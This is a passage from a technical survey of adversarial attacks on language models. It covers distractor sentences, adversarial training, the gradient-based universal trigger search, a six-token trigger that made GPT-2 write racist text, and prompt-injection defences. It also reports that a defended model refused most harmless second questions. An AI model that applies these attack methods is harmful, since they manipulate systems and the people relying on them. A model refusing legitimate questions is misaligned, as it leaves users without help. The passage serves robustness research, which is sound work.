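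The new inputs raised the AddSent score by 2.0 points with AddSentDiverse training, from 76.95 to 78.91, and by 2.2 points without adversarial training. These similar gains don't support Wang and Bansal's claim that the inputs improve robustness only in combination with adversarial training. Wang and Bansal reason that ordinary SQuAD has too few misleading sentences to teach a model how to use the inputs. The inputs more clearly helped the adversarially trained model on ordinary questions, where its score rose from 83.49 to 84.49, recovering most of its loss.

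Of the questions this final model got wrong on AddSent, it also got 63.7% wrong without a distractor. In a third of the errors, it took its answer from the distractor. Most of these distractors either had a changed name, which the antonym inputs can't detect, or were malformed and actually answered the question. The model's error rate on AddSent was therefore much closer to its ordinary error rate than it was for models in 2017.

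The retrained model could still score below 78.91 on other insertions. All four attacks build their sentences by the same rules, from an altered question and a false answer of the right type, and differ only in where they place the sentence and which false answer they use. Wang and Bansal did not test the retrained model against a word-by-word search such as AddAny, so their scores are only upper limits on its worst-case accuracy over all possible insertions.

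### Why added text is hard to cover in training

Adversarial training is supposed to approximate the worst-case objective, which uses the most damaging member of the perturbation set B(P). For images, the trainer can run a fast gradient attack on the current model at every training step, so the attacks change as the model does. Jia and Liang considered this infeasible for slower text attacks. A full AddAny search takes about 5,400 queries, so attacking 10,000 questions once would take about 54 million, and the trainer would have to repeat the searches as the model changed.

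Distractor training instead uses sentences written in advance by a generator G, such as AddSent's rules. Let P be a paragraph with its question, y the correct answer, and P ⊕ s the same paragraph with sentence s inserted. The training objective is then roughly

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(P,y)}\Big[L(\theta,P,y) + \mathbb{E}_{s\sim G(P)}\,L(\theta,P\oplus s,y)\Big]$$

Retraining replaces the maximum over B(P) with an average over the sentences that G writes. This average has two weaknesses, because G's sentences are a tiny part of the additive set and they resemble each other. Suppose a simple test, such as whether a sentence is last and mentions Jeff Dean, picks out every sentence from G and no others. A model can use this test to skip those sentences and read the rest as before. Its loss on P ⊕ s is then the same as on P, so training does little to make it compare the added sentence with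 the question.

A model is less able to use this shortcut against word replacement. If an attacker changes "superb" to "excellent" in a film review, a classifier that skips the suspicious word also loses its evidence that the review is positive. The trainer can also cover every permitted word at each position, but there is no such list for added sentences.

Substitution training can still overfit, because the word lists also come from a generator, such as one that picks the nearest neighbours in a particular vector space. A model trained on those neighbours may do no better on a synonym missing from the list. In the closest experiment to this, reported in *Benchmarking Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension Models*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2020) trained RoBERTa on texts in which they had swapped neighbouring letters in important words. Its accuracy on such texts rose from 69.4% to 74.1%,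 but its accuracy on texts with inserted distractors fell from 62.3% to 57.8%.

Substitution is thus easier to defend against only within the stated lists. A defender can check everything on them, but real attackers may use other words. Against added text, a defender can train on increasingly varied sentences, as Wang and Bansal did, but each new generator may have its own regularities.

### A third shortcut

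Si and colleagues found such a regularity while working with RACE, a collection of English exams in which each question has four possible answers. Their version of AddSent inserts two sentences at random positions and takes the false answers from the question's wrong options. A model therefore can't identify these distractors by their position or from a fixed list of answers.

Training on these distractors raised RoBERTa's accuracy under this attack from 62.3% to 88.0%. The same model scored only 82.1% on ordinary questions, which is suspicious because adding misleading sentences shouldn't make questions easier. Si and colleagues therefore inserted a helpful sentence that combined the original question with the correct answer. On this test, RoBERTa scored 95.8% without adversarial training but 19.7% with it, below the 25% expected from guessing.

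The trained model had apparently learned that an answer option next to a copy of the question is wrong, which was always true in its adversarial training examples. This rule also explains how distractors could raise its score, since each one marks an option to rule out. When Si and colleagues trained RoBERTa on all four of their attacks together, its average accuracy on those attacks rose from 62.4% to 85.3%, but its score on the helpful sentences was even lower, at 11.3%.

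Wang and Bansal's distractors also resemble the question and never contain the correct answer, so their model may have learned a similar rule. A model that rejected every sentence resembling the question would do badly on ordinary SQuAD, where the answer often comes from such a sentence, and theirs did not. But none of their attacks could reveal a milder version of the rule, because it would work against all of them.

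### Do the gains reach new kinds of distractor?

Maharana and Bansal (2020), in *Adversarial Augmentation Policy Search for Domain and Cross-Lingual Generalization in Reading Comprehension*, tested this more directly. They trained RoBERTa on AddSentDiverse, then tested it on alterations it had not seen in training. Their data was SQuAD 2.0, a later version that adds 50,000 questions the model should leave unanswered because the paragraph doesn't answer them.

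| Alteration | F1, ordinary training | F1, AddSentDiverse training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two distractors instead of one | 45.31 | 76.52 |
| Answer sentence reworded | 71.97 | 77.28 |
| Question paraphrased | 43.67 | 45.23 |
| Answer sentence replaced by a distractor | 77.75 | 70.91 |

Retraining helped most when the test added more distractors of the kind used in training. When a distractor replaced the real evidence, the model did worse than it had before retraining. It may have learned to prefer the real answer when both were present, without learning to reject a false answer when the real one was missing.

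Another result in the same paper is hard to reconcile with this, so the evidence on missing answers is mixed. Maharana and Bansal used an automatic search to decide how often to apply each alteration in training. One of the resulting mixtures never removed the answer sentence, yet the model trained on it scored 90.18 on that test.

The most novel distractor in their experiments contains the correct answer's words in a false statement, and the model gets no credit for choosing them there. Training on a mixture of AddSentDiverse, paraphrased questions and reworded answer sentences raised the score on this test from 68.91 to 80.87. This is some evidence that the training helps against a new kind of distractor, although the false statement still comes from an altered question.

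When Maharana and Bansal trained a model on equal shares of all their alterations, it scored 79.44 with two distractors but only 68.00 with one. This is strange, because a reader who compared each sentence with the question should find two distractors at least as hard as one. Maharana and Bansal don't explain the difference, but a model that detects distractors by their style might detect two more easily than one.

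### Fine-tuning language models

Researchers later found similar problems with large language models. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two models on correct answers to questions with added distractors. On tests with random documents, unrelated conversations or distractors written for the question, average scores fell in five of six comparisons. Qwen3-4B fell from 24.6 to 16.7 on the purpose-written distractors. With reinforcement learning, it scored 31.5 on them when rewarded for correct answers and 33.4 when also rewarded for finding the useful information. The same procedure produced the purpose-written distractors for training and testing, so these gains don't show robustness to new kinds of distractor.

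Prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in text that a model is processing for someone else, provides related evidence. *SecAlign* (2024) tested two defences, StruQ and SecAlign, that were trained with the injected instruction at the end of the text. With the instruction at the start, attacks succeeded 54.7% of the time on an undefended model, 2.1% with StruQ and 11.0% with SecAlign. Both defences did better with the instruction at the end, at 0.1% and 6.5%, but most of their protection carried over to the new position, unlike BiDAF's.

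Position still affected these defences in another way, by changing how often a defended model refused harmless questions. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, put two harmless exam questions in one prompt. A Llama 3 model defended with StruQ refused 6% of the first questions and 90% of the second, compared with 0.5% and 4% for the undefended model. A test that counted only successful attacks would miss these refusals.

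Li and colleagues also found that separate filters for screening prompts often rejected harmless ones containing words common in attacks. These words played a similar role to BiDAF's list of known fake answers. Removing them lowered one filter's rejection rate from 53.9% to 23.8%, but another's only from 58.5% to 47.7%.

Some newer training methods vary the position. *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) places the injected instruction at random. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) adds one to three competing instructions and up to three irrelevant passages to each example but keeps the correct output the same, so a model that relies on position or phrasing has a higher loss. Both methods take their competing instructions from ordinary training data, which is very different from text an attacker has optimised against the model.

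## 2018–2019: universal triggers found by gradient search

AddAny, the word-by-word search from 2017, chose ten new words for each question and needed thousands of queries to do so. In 2019, two groups, one of them Wallace and colleagues, published a kind of attack in which the attacker searches once and adds the same trigger to every text. Other people can then use the trigger without having access to the model or knowing how the search worked.

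### From images to text

The idea came from image classification, where attackers used to compute a different pattern of noise for each picture. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a single pattern v that changes the label of most pictures x. For a classifier k, they required

$$\|v\| \le \xi \quad\text{and}\quad \Pr_x\big(k(x+v)\neq k(x)\big) \ge 1-\delta$$

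Here ξ limits the strength of the noise, and 1 − δ is the share of pictures whose label has to change. Their program went through a set of pictures one at a time. Whenever the current noise didn't change a picture's label, the program added the smallest extra noise that would, then brought the total back within the limit ξ.

The patterns were built from 10,000 pictures and tested on 50,000 new ones. They changed between 77.8% and 93.7% of the labels, depending on the network, although no pixel value moved by more than 10 on a scale of about 250. A pattern built from only 500 pictures still changed over 30% of the labels on one network. The networks mostly assigned the altered pictures to a few classes. Some patterns also worked well on networks they weren't built for, and one built for VGG-19 changed at least 53% of the labels on each of five others.

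A universal attack on text adds whole tokens instead of noise.

### One trigger for all texts, or one for each

Wallace and colleagues' attacker picks a target label ỹ and looks for the sequence of tokens t that minimizes the average loss for that label:

$$\min_{t}\; \mathbb{E}_{P}\big[L(\theta,\; t+P,\; \tilde y)\big]$$

P ranges over the texts that the attacker wants the model to get wrong, such as positive film reviews when ỹ is "negative". A low loss for ỹ means the model gives the wrong label a high probability. In the formula, the trigger comes before the text, but the attacker can also put it at the end. Researchers still use this objective, for example in *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026).

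In the worst-case objective behind adversarial training, the attacker picks the most damaging addition for each text, and the average comes afterwards. With a universal trigger, the attacker has to choose before seeing the text, so the average comes first. This can only make the attack weaker. Mummadi, Brox and Metzen (2018), in *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training*, proved this for noise on images, and the same argument works for added tokens. If y is the correct label, whose loss the attacker wants to raise, then

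$$\max_{t}\; \mathbb{E}_{P}\big[L(\theta,\,t+P,\,y)\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{P}\Big[\max_{t} L(\theta,\,t+P,\,y)\Big]$$

To see why, take the best universal trigger. On any one text, its loss is at most the loss from the best trigger for that text. Since this holds for every text, it also holds for the average. Suppose there are only two texts and two possible triggers, with these losses:

| | Trigger A | Trigger B | Better trigger for this text |
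| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Text 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Average | 2 | 1 | 2.5 |

An attacker who must use the same trigger on both texts picks A and gets an average loss of 2. An attacker who can choose a trigger for each text uses A on the first and B on the second, and gets an average loss of 2.5. The two attackers do equally well only if a single trigger is best for every text.

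A defence that works against every possible addition to a text also works against universal triggers of the same length and position, but a model might resist every universal trigger and still fail against words chosen for each text. The best words for each text are at least as damaging as the best universal trigger, though a careful universal search may find more damaging words than a hasty per-input one. For images, *Universal Adversarial Training* (2018) notes that universal perturbations are often larger than those made for a single picture.

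Mummadi and colleagues also point out that different inputs pull a shared perturbation in different directions. Because cross-entropy has no upper limit, an attacker who maximizes the loss on the correct label can then get a high average by making the model extremely wrong about a few inputs while it stays right about the rest. They cap the loss to prevent this.

Minimizing the loss for a wrong label largely avoids the problem. Raising that label's probability from 0.9 to 0.99 lowers the loss by only 0.1, while raising it from 0.1 to 0.5 lowers it by 1.6. The search therefore gains most from texts that the model still classifies correctly.

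### Estimating the effect of a replacement

A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 1.25 × 10^14 possible three-token triggers. Even if the attacker changes one position at a time, testing every token in that position requires running the model 50,000 times on each text in the sample. Wallace and colleagues avoided most of this work by using a method from *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017).

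HotFlip is a per-input attack that mainly changes characters. It represents each character as a one-hot vector, a list with one entry for every character in the alphabet, all of them 0 except for a 1 at the character in question. If J is the loss and x is this list, then replacing character a with character b changes the loss by approximately

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial x^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial J}{\partial x^{(a)}}$$

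The attacker runs the model forwards once to get the loss and backwards once to get the gradient, which estimates how every possible replacement at every position would change the loss. Ebrahimi and colleagues could make a news article classifier choose a wrong class with at least 0.9 confidence for more than 90% of articles by changing at most a tenth of the characters.

HotFlip was much less successful when it replaced whole words. To preserve the meaning of a film review, Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed a replacement only if the new word had a similar embedding and the same part of speech, and they did not replace common function words. Under these rules, they found successful attacks with one or two changes for only 41 reviews, 2% of those the model had classified correctly. An attacker who adds words doesn't need such rules, because the original review stays intact.

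### The search, step by step

Wallace and colleagues' search applies the same estimate to the tokens of a trigger and averages it over many texts.

1. Choose a length and fill the trigger with a neutral word, such as "the the the". Attach it to every text in a batch.
2. Run the model on the batch and compute the gradient of the target label's loss with respect to the embedding of each trigger token. Average the gradients over the batch.
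3. At one position, estimate the effect of every token in the vocabulary and keep those with the lowest estimates, for example the best 20.
4. Put each of these candidates into the trigger, run the model on the batch again, and keep the one with the lowest true loss.
5. Go on to the next position. After the last one, take a new batch and start again, until the trigger settles.

If e is the current token's embedding, e′ the candidate's and g the average gradient, the estimate in the third step is

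$$(e'-e)^{\top} g$$

This is the HotFlip formula written with embeddings, and the attacker now wants the lowest value because the loss is the one for the wrong label. Suppose that embeddings have only two dimensions, the current token is at (0, 0) and the gradient is (1, −2). Three candidates then get these scores:

| Candidate | Calculation | Estimated change in loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 1) | 1 × 1 + 1 × (−2) | −1 |
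| (1, 0) | 1 × 1 + 0 × (−2) | 1 |
| (−0.5, 1) | −0.5 × 1 + 1 × (−2) | −2.5 |

The estimate ranks the third candidate best, but if the current loss is 2, it can't fall by 2.5, because cross-entropy is never negative. The estimate assumes that the loss changes along a straight line, which is accurate only close to the current embedding, and other tokens may be far away. The fourth step therefore measures the true loss. If that loss were 1.2 for (1, 1) and 1.6 for (−0.5, 1), the search would keep (1, 1), even though the estimate ranked it lower.

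Checking more candidates in this way greatly improved results in a sentiment test. Wallace and colleagues also used beam search, which keeps several versions of the trigger at each step instead of one. With 20 candidates and a beam of five, the search tries up to 100 combinations at each position and keeps the five with the lowest loss. Beam search made little or no difference for classifiers but helped a lot on SQuAD. Searches from different random starting points ended with similar losses, so a model seems to have many effective triggers.

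Behjati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues worked in parallel and used a different search, called gradient projection, in *Universal Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*. It moves each embedding along the gradient, usually to a point that matches no word, and then picks the word whose embedding is closest in direction to that point.

Wallace and colleagues tried a version that picks the nearest embedding, and found that it converged more slowly. One possible reason is that a step can be too small to change the trigger. In the example above, a step of 0.1 against the gradient leads from (0, 0) to (−0.1, 0.2), where the nearest token is still the one at (0, 0).

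### News, reviews and contracts

Behjati and colleagues attacked classifiers that sort news articles into four categories. Their main model was an LSTM, a network that reads a text one word at a time and updates a memory after each word. Adding the word "abandonware" to the beginning of every article lowered the LSTM's accuracy from 93.42% to 49.72%.

| Words added at the beginning | LSTM | LSTM with averaged outputs | LSTM reading in both directions |
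| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 93.42 | 92.80 | 93.23 |
| 1 | 49.72 | 87.92 | 89.07 |
| 3 | 25.35 | 25.23 | 28.53 |
| 5 | 25.84 | 25.00 | 25.01 |

A single word caused a large drop in accuracy only for the plain LSTM; the other two designs lost just four or five points. Three words caused a large drop in all three. The test set has equally many articles in each category, so a classifier that put every article in one category would score 25%. The LSTM came close to doing this, labeling nearly every article as science and technology. Five random words lowered accuracy by only about 5%, so the damage came from the choice of words and not just from the extra text.

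The effect of a short trigger also depended on its position. One word lowered the LSTM's accuracy to 49.72% at the beginning of the article, 92% in the middle and 88.72% at the end. Ten words lowered it to about 25% in all three places, so an attacker who can't choose the position may be able to compensate with a longer trigger.

Wallace and colleagues attacked a sentiment classifier based on a bidirectional LSTM. Their search, which excluded sentiment words, returned "zoning tapping fiennes". Putting these three words in front of positive reviews lowered accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. The trigger "comedy comedy blutarsky" lowered accuracy on negative reviews from 86.6% to 23.6%. A single word lowered accuracy on positive reviews to 46%, and ten words lowered it to 13%. The triggers had these effects on reviews that the search had not used.

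A second sentiment model used ELMo, which gives a word a different embedding in each context and so has no fixed list of word embeddings for the third step to score. Wallace and colleagues instead searched over characters and added one meaningless four-character word. Accuracy fell from 89.1% to 51.5% on positive reviews and from 90.1% to 52.2% on negative ones.

Xu, Broda and colleagues (2022), in *Attack on Unfair ToS Clause Detection*, ran the same search against LEGAL-BERT, which, unlike the earlier models, is a transformer. They had trained it to find unfair clauses in online platforms' terms of service. An eight-token trigger in the middle of each unfair clause lowered the model's accuracy on these clauses from 80.1% to 16.9%. As before, longer triggers did more damage, and triggers generally worked best at the beginning of the clause.

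### One word against inference models

The Stanford Natural Language Inference dataset (SNLI) takes its premises from photo captions. Its three labels are entailment, contradiction and neutral, which means that the premise leaves open whether the hypothesis is true. Wallace and colleagues added one word to the start of the hypothesis. They found the words by averaging the gradients of two models, ESIM and the Decomposable Attention model (DA), and kept a third model, DA-ELMo, out of the search to test whether the attack transferred to it. The table gives the accuracy for some of the words.

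| Correct label | Added word | ESIM | DA | DA-ELMo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Entailment | None | 89.49 | 89.46 | 90.88 |
| Entailment | nobody | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| Entailment | championship | 0.83 | 0.06 | 0.77 |
| Neutral | None | 84.62 | 79.71 | 83.04 |
| Neutral | nobody | 0.53 | 8.45 | 13.61 |
| Contradiction | None | 86.31 | 84.80 | 85.17 |
| Contradiction | joyously | 73.31 | 70.93 | 60.67 |

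With "nobody" in front of the hypothesis, DA classified 99.43% of the entailment examples as contradictions. The attack also transferred to DA-ELMo, which was not used in the search. The five strongest words lowered its accuracy on these examples by an average of 90.3 points, slightly more than for the two models used in the search.

Some of the predictions counted as errors may be correct, because the added word can change what the hypothesis means. "Nobody" in front of "A man is outdoors" is ungrammatical, but a reader could take it as a denial. "Sad", another of the five words, could turn the hypothesis into a claim that a sad man is outdoors, and the premise may not mention his mood. Wallace and colleagues report no test of how people would label such hypotheses. "Championship" is harder to explain this way, and with it added, DA classified 98.4% of the entailment examples as neutral.

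### Words that give away the label

Online workers wrote SNLI's hypotheses. For each caption, a worker wrote one sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, found that the workers' writing habits often revealed the label. A simple classifier given only the hypothesis got 67% of the labels right, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label.

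Negation is an easy way to contradict a caption, so words like "nobody" and "nothing" often appear in contradictions. "Sleeping" contradicts almost any activity, and "cat" contradicts many pictures of dogs. To write a sentence that might be true, workers often added a detail the caption didn't mention, such as "tall" or "sad".

To measure how strongly a word goes with a label, Gururangan and colleagues used pointwise mutual information (PMI):

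$$\text{PMI}(w,c) = \log \frac{p(w,c)}{p(w)\,p(c)}$$

The fraction is how often word w and class c occur together, divided by how often they would if they were unrelated. If the three classes are equally common and a word occurs only in contradictions, the fraction is 3 and the PMI is log 3, or about 1.1. Rare words can reach this value by chance, so Gururangan and colleagues added 100 to each count. A word that occurs ten times, always in contradictions, then has counts of 110, 100 and 100, and its PMI is close to zero.

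Wallace and colleagues ranked all the words in SNLI's hypotheses by their PMI with each label and looked up their triggers. "Nobody" had the highest PMI with contradiction, and most of the other triggers also ranked near the top for their target label. Exceptions included "adoptive", a trigger for neutral that ranked only at the 27th percentile.

They also tried the reverse, taking words with a high PMI straight from the data without any search. Adding "no" to the front of the entailment examples lowered DA's accuracy to 2.26%, "tv" lowered it to 1.45% and "naked" to 3.77%. This is stronger evidence than the ranking because it shows that the association is enough for an attack, even with a word like "tv" that doesn't negate anything. *MINIMAL* (2021) later found triggers for SNLI without using the dataset, by searching on artificial hypotheses generated from the model, so the associations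 are also in the trained model.

The same approach worked less well on contracts. Xu and colleagues took the eight words most associated with fair clauses, using a measure that favors frequent words, and added them to unfair clauses. The model's accuracy fell from 80% to about 60%, a much smaller loss than with the best gradient triggers. When they chose the words by ordinary pointwise mutual information (PMI), accuracy fell only to about 76%.

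Triggers reduced accuracy much less on SNLI's contradiction examples, by 8 to 19 points on average. Wallace and colleagues suspect that the models recognize entailment by the words that the premise and hypothesis share. Models could learn this from SNLI, where 8.8% of entailed hypotheses consist entirely of words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. A fixed trigger can't imitate this clue because it can't contain the right words for every premise.

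DA's predictions fit this explanation. Without a trigger, DA labeled 5.1% of the contradictions as entailment. Each of the five strongest triggers lowered this share, to between 0.03% and 2.87%. Almost all the new errors were contradictions that DA labeled as neutral.

### Choosing the answer on SQuAD

On SQuAD, Wallace and colleagues tried to make a system give a particular wrong answer. They fixed one answer for each type of question, such as "new york" for questions beginning with "where", and searched for other tokens to put around it. The loss was the sum of the cross-entropies for the start and the end of this answer. One result for "where" questions was

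"; : ' where new york may area where they"

They used the BiDAF system and 2,000 questions from the training data to find the triggers, then put them at the beginning of paragraphs from the development set. An attack counted as a success only if the system's answer exactly matched the chosen answer. The table shows the success rates in per cent, including those for adding only the chosen answer.

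| Question | Number of questions | Answer alone, BiDAF | Trigger, BiDAF | Trigger, QANet | Trigger, BiDAF with ELMo | Trigger, BiDAF with characters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Why | 155 | 0.6 | 31.6 | 14.2 | 49.7 | 20.6 |
| Who | 1,109 | 13.8 | 48.3 | 21.9 | 4.2 | 15.4 |
| When | 713 | 28.6 | 44.0 | 20.8 | 31.4 | 18.0 |
| Where | 478 | 16.9 | 46.7 | 9.4 | 5.9 | 9.4 |

The surrounding words matter most for "why" questions, where adding the answer alone almost never worked. For that answer, Wallace and colleagues had chosen a violent phrase that doesn't occur in SQuAD. For "when" questions, adding just a date was enough in more than a quarter of cases.

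An attacker can also replace the target answer with another of the same type, keeping the other tokens, without a new search. When Wallace and colleagues replaced "new york" with "los angeles", the success rate rose to 49.2%. New answers also raised the rate for "why" and "when" questions, to 44.5% and 45.3%, but for "who" questions "jeff dean" did somewhat worse than "donald trump".

### Transfer to other reading systems

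The last three columns of the table show results for systems that were not used in the search. QANet has a different design, and the two other versions of BiDAF represent words differently. Wallace and colleagues say that the triggers readily transfer to these systems, but the answer alone accounts for some of their success. On "when" questions against QANet, the full trigger succeeded 20.8% of the time and the date alone succeeded 19.2% of the time. The surrounding words added more on "where" questions against the character version of BiDAF, raising the success rate from 0.2% for the answer alone to 9.4% for the full trigger.

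To make the triggers less specific to one system, Wallace and colleagues trained a second copy of BiDAF from a different random start and searched with both copies together. The "why" trigger stayed the same. For the other three types of question, the triggers transferred better to other models in seven of nine cases. The largest gain was for "where" questions against the ELMo version, from 5.9% to 30.7% success. Success against the original BiDAF fell by 4 to 14 percentage points.

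Removing tokens from a trigger always made it less effective against BiDAF, but could make it more effective against other models. A shortened "why" trigger succeeded 72.9% of the time against the ELMo version, up from 49.7% for the full trigger. The paper's abstract reports this result as 72%, but it isn't pure transfer, because Wallace and colleagues queried the ELMo version to decide which tokens to remove. The improvement still suggests that some of the tokens had been useful only against BiDAF. Work on transfer from 2020 onwards reports more mixed results.

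### Why the SQuAD triggers work

SQuAD's triggers might simply be words that often occur with the target, as SNLI's are. "Because" is a candidate, since it often comes before the answer to a "why" question. Wallace and colleagues tested this explanation by computing the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between each question type and the words within four tokens of the correct answer.

"Because" had the highest PMI of any word before the answers to "why" questions. But the trigger for "why" questions also contains "why" and "how", which never occur in that position, and the "when" trigger from the two-copy search contains "evergreen", which never occurs shortly after the answer to a "when" question. An association in the training data can't explain why these words are in the triggers.

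Wallace and colleagues then built triggers from associated words alone. For each type of question, they made twenty triggers by drawing words at random from the ten with the highest PMI, and reported the trigger that did best on average across their systems. The table compares this trigger's success against BiDAF with the success of the triggers from the two-copy search, which they also shuffled and moved to the end of the paragraph.

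| Question | Answer alone | Words with high PMI | Trigger from the search | Shuffled, average of ten | Shuffled, best of ten | Moved to the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Why | 0.6 | 0.0 | 31.6 | 1.7 | 6.5 | 37.4 |
| Who | 13.8 | 25.5 | 34.4 | 27.8 | 30.7 | 13.5 |
| When | 28.6 | 29.1 | 39.4 | 21.2 | 38.0 | 13.9 |
| Where | 16.9 | 19.9 | 42.9 | 34.8 | 40.8 | 31.6 |

Words with a high PMI helped the attack noticeably for "who" questions but hardly at all for the others. On SNLI, single words taken from the data were nearly as damaging as the triggers found by the search. Only twenty random combinations were tried, so a better combination of associated words might exist. However, PMI is calculated for each word separately and ignores order, which matters here. Shuffling the "why" trigger lowered its success rate from 31.6% to an average of 1.7%. A "when" trigger in random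 order did worse on average than the date alone, so the same words can help or hurt depending on their order.

Position in the paragraph had a less consistent effect. The search had optimized the triggers for the beginning of the paragraph, and moving them to the end made three of the four less effective but the "why" trigger more effective.

A second explanation is that the systems look for an answer of the right type. A "when" question needs a date, and the trigger contains one. To test this, Wallace and colleagues reduced every question to its question word, so that "When was the battle?" became "When?", and added the triggers again. BiDAF gave the attacker's answer to 96.0% of the "why" questions and to all of the others.

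Wallace and colleagues conclude that the models are heavily biased towards the trigger's answer because it seems to fit the type of question. They cite *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?* (Sugawara, Inui and colleagues, 2018) for the claim that predictions often stay the same when only the question word is left. But Sugawara and colleagues' results for SQuAD are less extreme than this suggests, because BiDAF needed more than the first word of the question to find most of the correct answers. Its F1 score fell from 77.2 to 14.9 when it was given only the first word, which is usually the question word. With the first four words, it scored 44.6.

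The test with shortened questions therefore shows only that the trigger's answer beats every other candidate in the paragraph, including other dates or places, when BiDAF has just the type of answer to go on. With the full question, the other words often lead BiDAF to the real evidence, and the trigger succeeds in fewer than half of cases. Sugawara and colleagues found that BiDAF scored 80.6 when the correct answer was in the sentence that shared the most words with the question, and 66.4 when it wasn't. A universal trigger can't contain the names and nouns of a question its author has never seen, whereas AddSent copies most of them into its distractor.

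This doesn't explain why the model prefers the trigger's answer to other answers of the same type. BiDAF compares the words of the paragraph with those of the question, and one of the triggers for "who" questions ends in "who who who". Repeating the question word next to the answer may make the match look stronger. That would also explain why the trigger for "why" questions contains the word "why", even though the word never comes just before a real answer to such a question. Wallace and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and it doesn't account for words like "evergreen".

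### A trigger for GPT-2

Wallace and colleagues searched for six tokens that would make GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, more likely to write racist text. GPT-2 generates text instead of choosing from a fixed set of labels, so they needed example text as the target of the search. They first used racist tweets as the target and other tweets as the users' inputs. Using thirty racist statements they wrote themselves as the target, with no user input, worked about as well.

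They then used the trigger to generate 100 texts with the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 117 million parameters, and judged 63% of them explicitly racist. The trigger is nonsense but includes the name of an ethnic group. That name alone was not enough to cause the result, since only 2% of the texts were explicitly racist when it was the whole input. The same trigger also worked on a version with 345 million parameters, producing explicitly racist texts 58% of the time.

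These percentages are imprecise. Wallace and colleagues sorted the texts by hand into four categories, which they admit is subjective, and their shares for the smaller model add up to 110%. They also counted only texts that GPT-2 generated from the trigger alone. They give examples in which a user's words follow the trigger and the output is still racist, but they don't report how often this happens. The experiment shows that a short meaningless sequence can strongly affect what a language model writes, and that the effect can carry over to a larger model of the same family. It is weaker evidence that the trigger is universal in the sense of working on most inputs.

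## 2020–2026: natural triggers, transfer and training against triggers

The triggers of 2019 worked but looked odd. The words in "zoning tapping fiennes" have an average frequency of 14 in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a collection of sentences from film reviews, compared with 6,700 for the words of ordinary reviews. A simple filter for rare words could catch this trigger. Some researchers therefore looked for triggers that read like English, while others tried to detect triggers or train models to withstand them.

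### Triggers that read like English

Song, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*, searched for whole phrases instead of single words. They used an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress sentences into lists of numbers and rebuild them. A generator turns random noise n into such a list z, and the decoder turns z into a phrase t:

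$$z = \text{Generator}(n), \qquad t = \text{Decoder}(z)$$

The attacker puts t in front of many texts, computes the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to n, and takes a step of size η that should raise the loss:

$$n_{i+1} = \Pi_{B_\epsilon(n_0)}\big[\,n_i + \eta\,\nabla_{n_i} L\,\big]$$

If a step takes the noise further than ε from its starting point n₀, the operation Π moves it back to the nearest permitted point. Without this limit, the noise could drift to values from which the decoder produces gibberish. Song and colleagues ran the search from 256 random starts. They ranked the resulting phrases by the classifier's accuracy plus 0.05 times the phrase's average loss per token under GPT-2. This loss is low for text that GPT-2 predicts well.

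The table compares their eight-word triggers with eight-word triggers from the 2019 search. It gives the classifier's accuracy in per cent on SST and the inference dataset SNLI.

| Examples attacked | No trigger | Natural trigger | 2019 search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SST, positive | 89.00 | 26.95 | 15.51 |
| SST, negative | 82.57 | 8.55 | 2.85 |
| SNLI, entailment | 89.76 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| SNLI, neutral | 86.52 | 3.26 | 0.00 |
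| SNLI, contradiction | 79.83 | 26.78 | 23.02 |

The natural triggers did somewhat less damage. The one for positive reviews was "the accident forced the empty windows shut down", which is still not quite grammatical. When online workers compared a natural trigger with one from the 2019 search, they judged the first more natural in 78% of cases. But they rated only 44% of the texts with natural triggers as natural, compared with 23% for the 2019 triggers and 83% for unaltered text.

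The SNLI results probably overstate how well the attack works. Song and colleagues put the trigger in front of the hypothesis, and the trigger for neutral examples was "the man drowned in hospital and died in". With these words added, many hypotheses would contradict the premise, so "contradiction" may be the correct answer. A readable trigger can add a claim to the text more easily than gibberish can. This matters less for film reviews, because a trigger about windows doesn't change the opinion the review expresses.

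The 2026 paper *Universal Adversarial Triggers* returns to the word-by-word search of 2019 and adds two restrictions. A filter keeps only triggers that follow a common grammatical pattern, such as adverb, adjective, noun. The search then maximizes

$$\text{score} = \text{classifier loss} - 0.00005 \times \text{perplexity} + 5$$

Perplexity is the exponential of a text's average loss per token under a language model, here GPT-2. If the model gave every token a probability of 1/100, the perplexity would be 100. The constant 5 does not affect the choice of trigger. The penalty is weak, since raising the perplexity from 200 to 2,000 lowers a trigger's score by only 0.09 points. It mainly excludes extremely improbable phrases.

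The best of these triggers cut accuracy on SST from 0.91 to 0.04 on positive reviews and from 0.89 to 0.12 on negative ones. The unrestricted search had lowered accuracy to 0.09 on both. Restricting the search can't make the best available trigger stronger, so the unrestricted search must have missed a stronger trigger for positive reviews.

The sample triggers also have a validity problem because they express sentiment themselves. They include "irredeemably disgusting garbage" for positive reviews and "wondrously radiant vitality" for negative ones. Putting the first phrase before a favourable review gives some reason to label the combined text negative. Wallace and colleagues had barred sentiment words like these from their triggers. Here even "bad bad bad", which needs no search, lowered accuracy on positive reviews to 0.38.

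### The price of keeping the label

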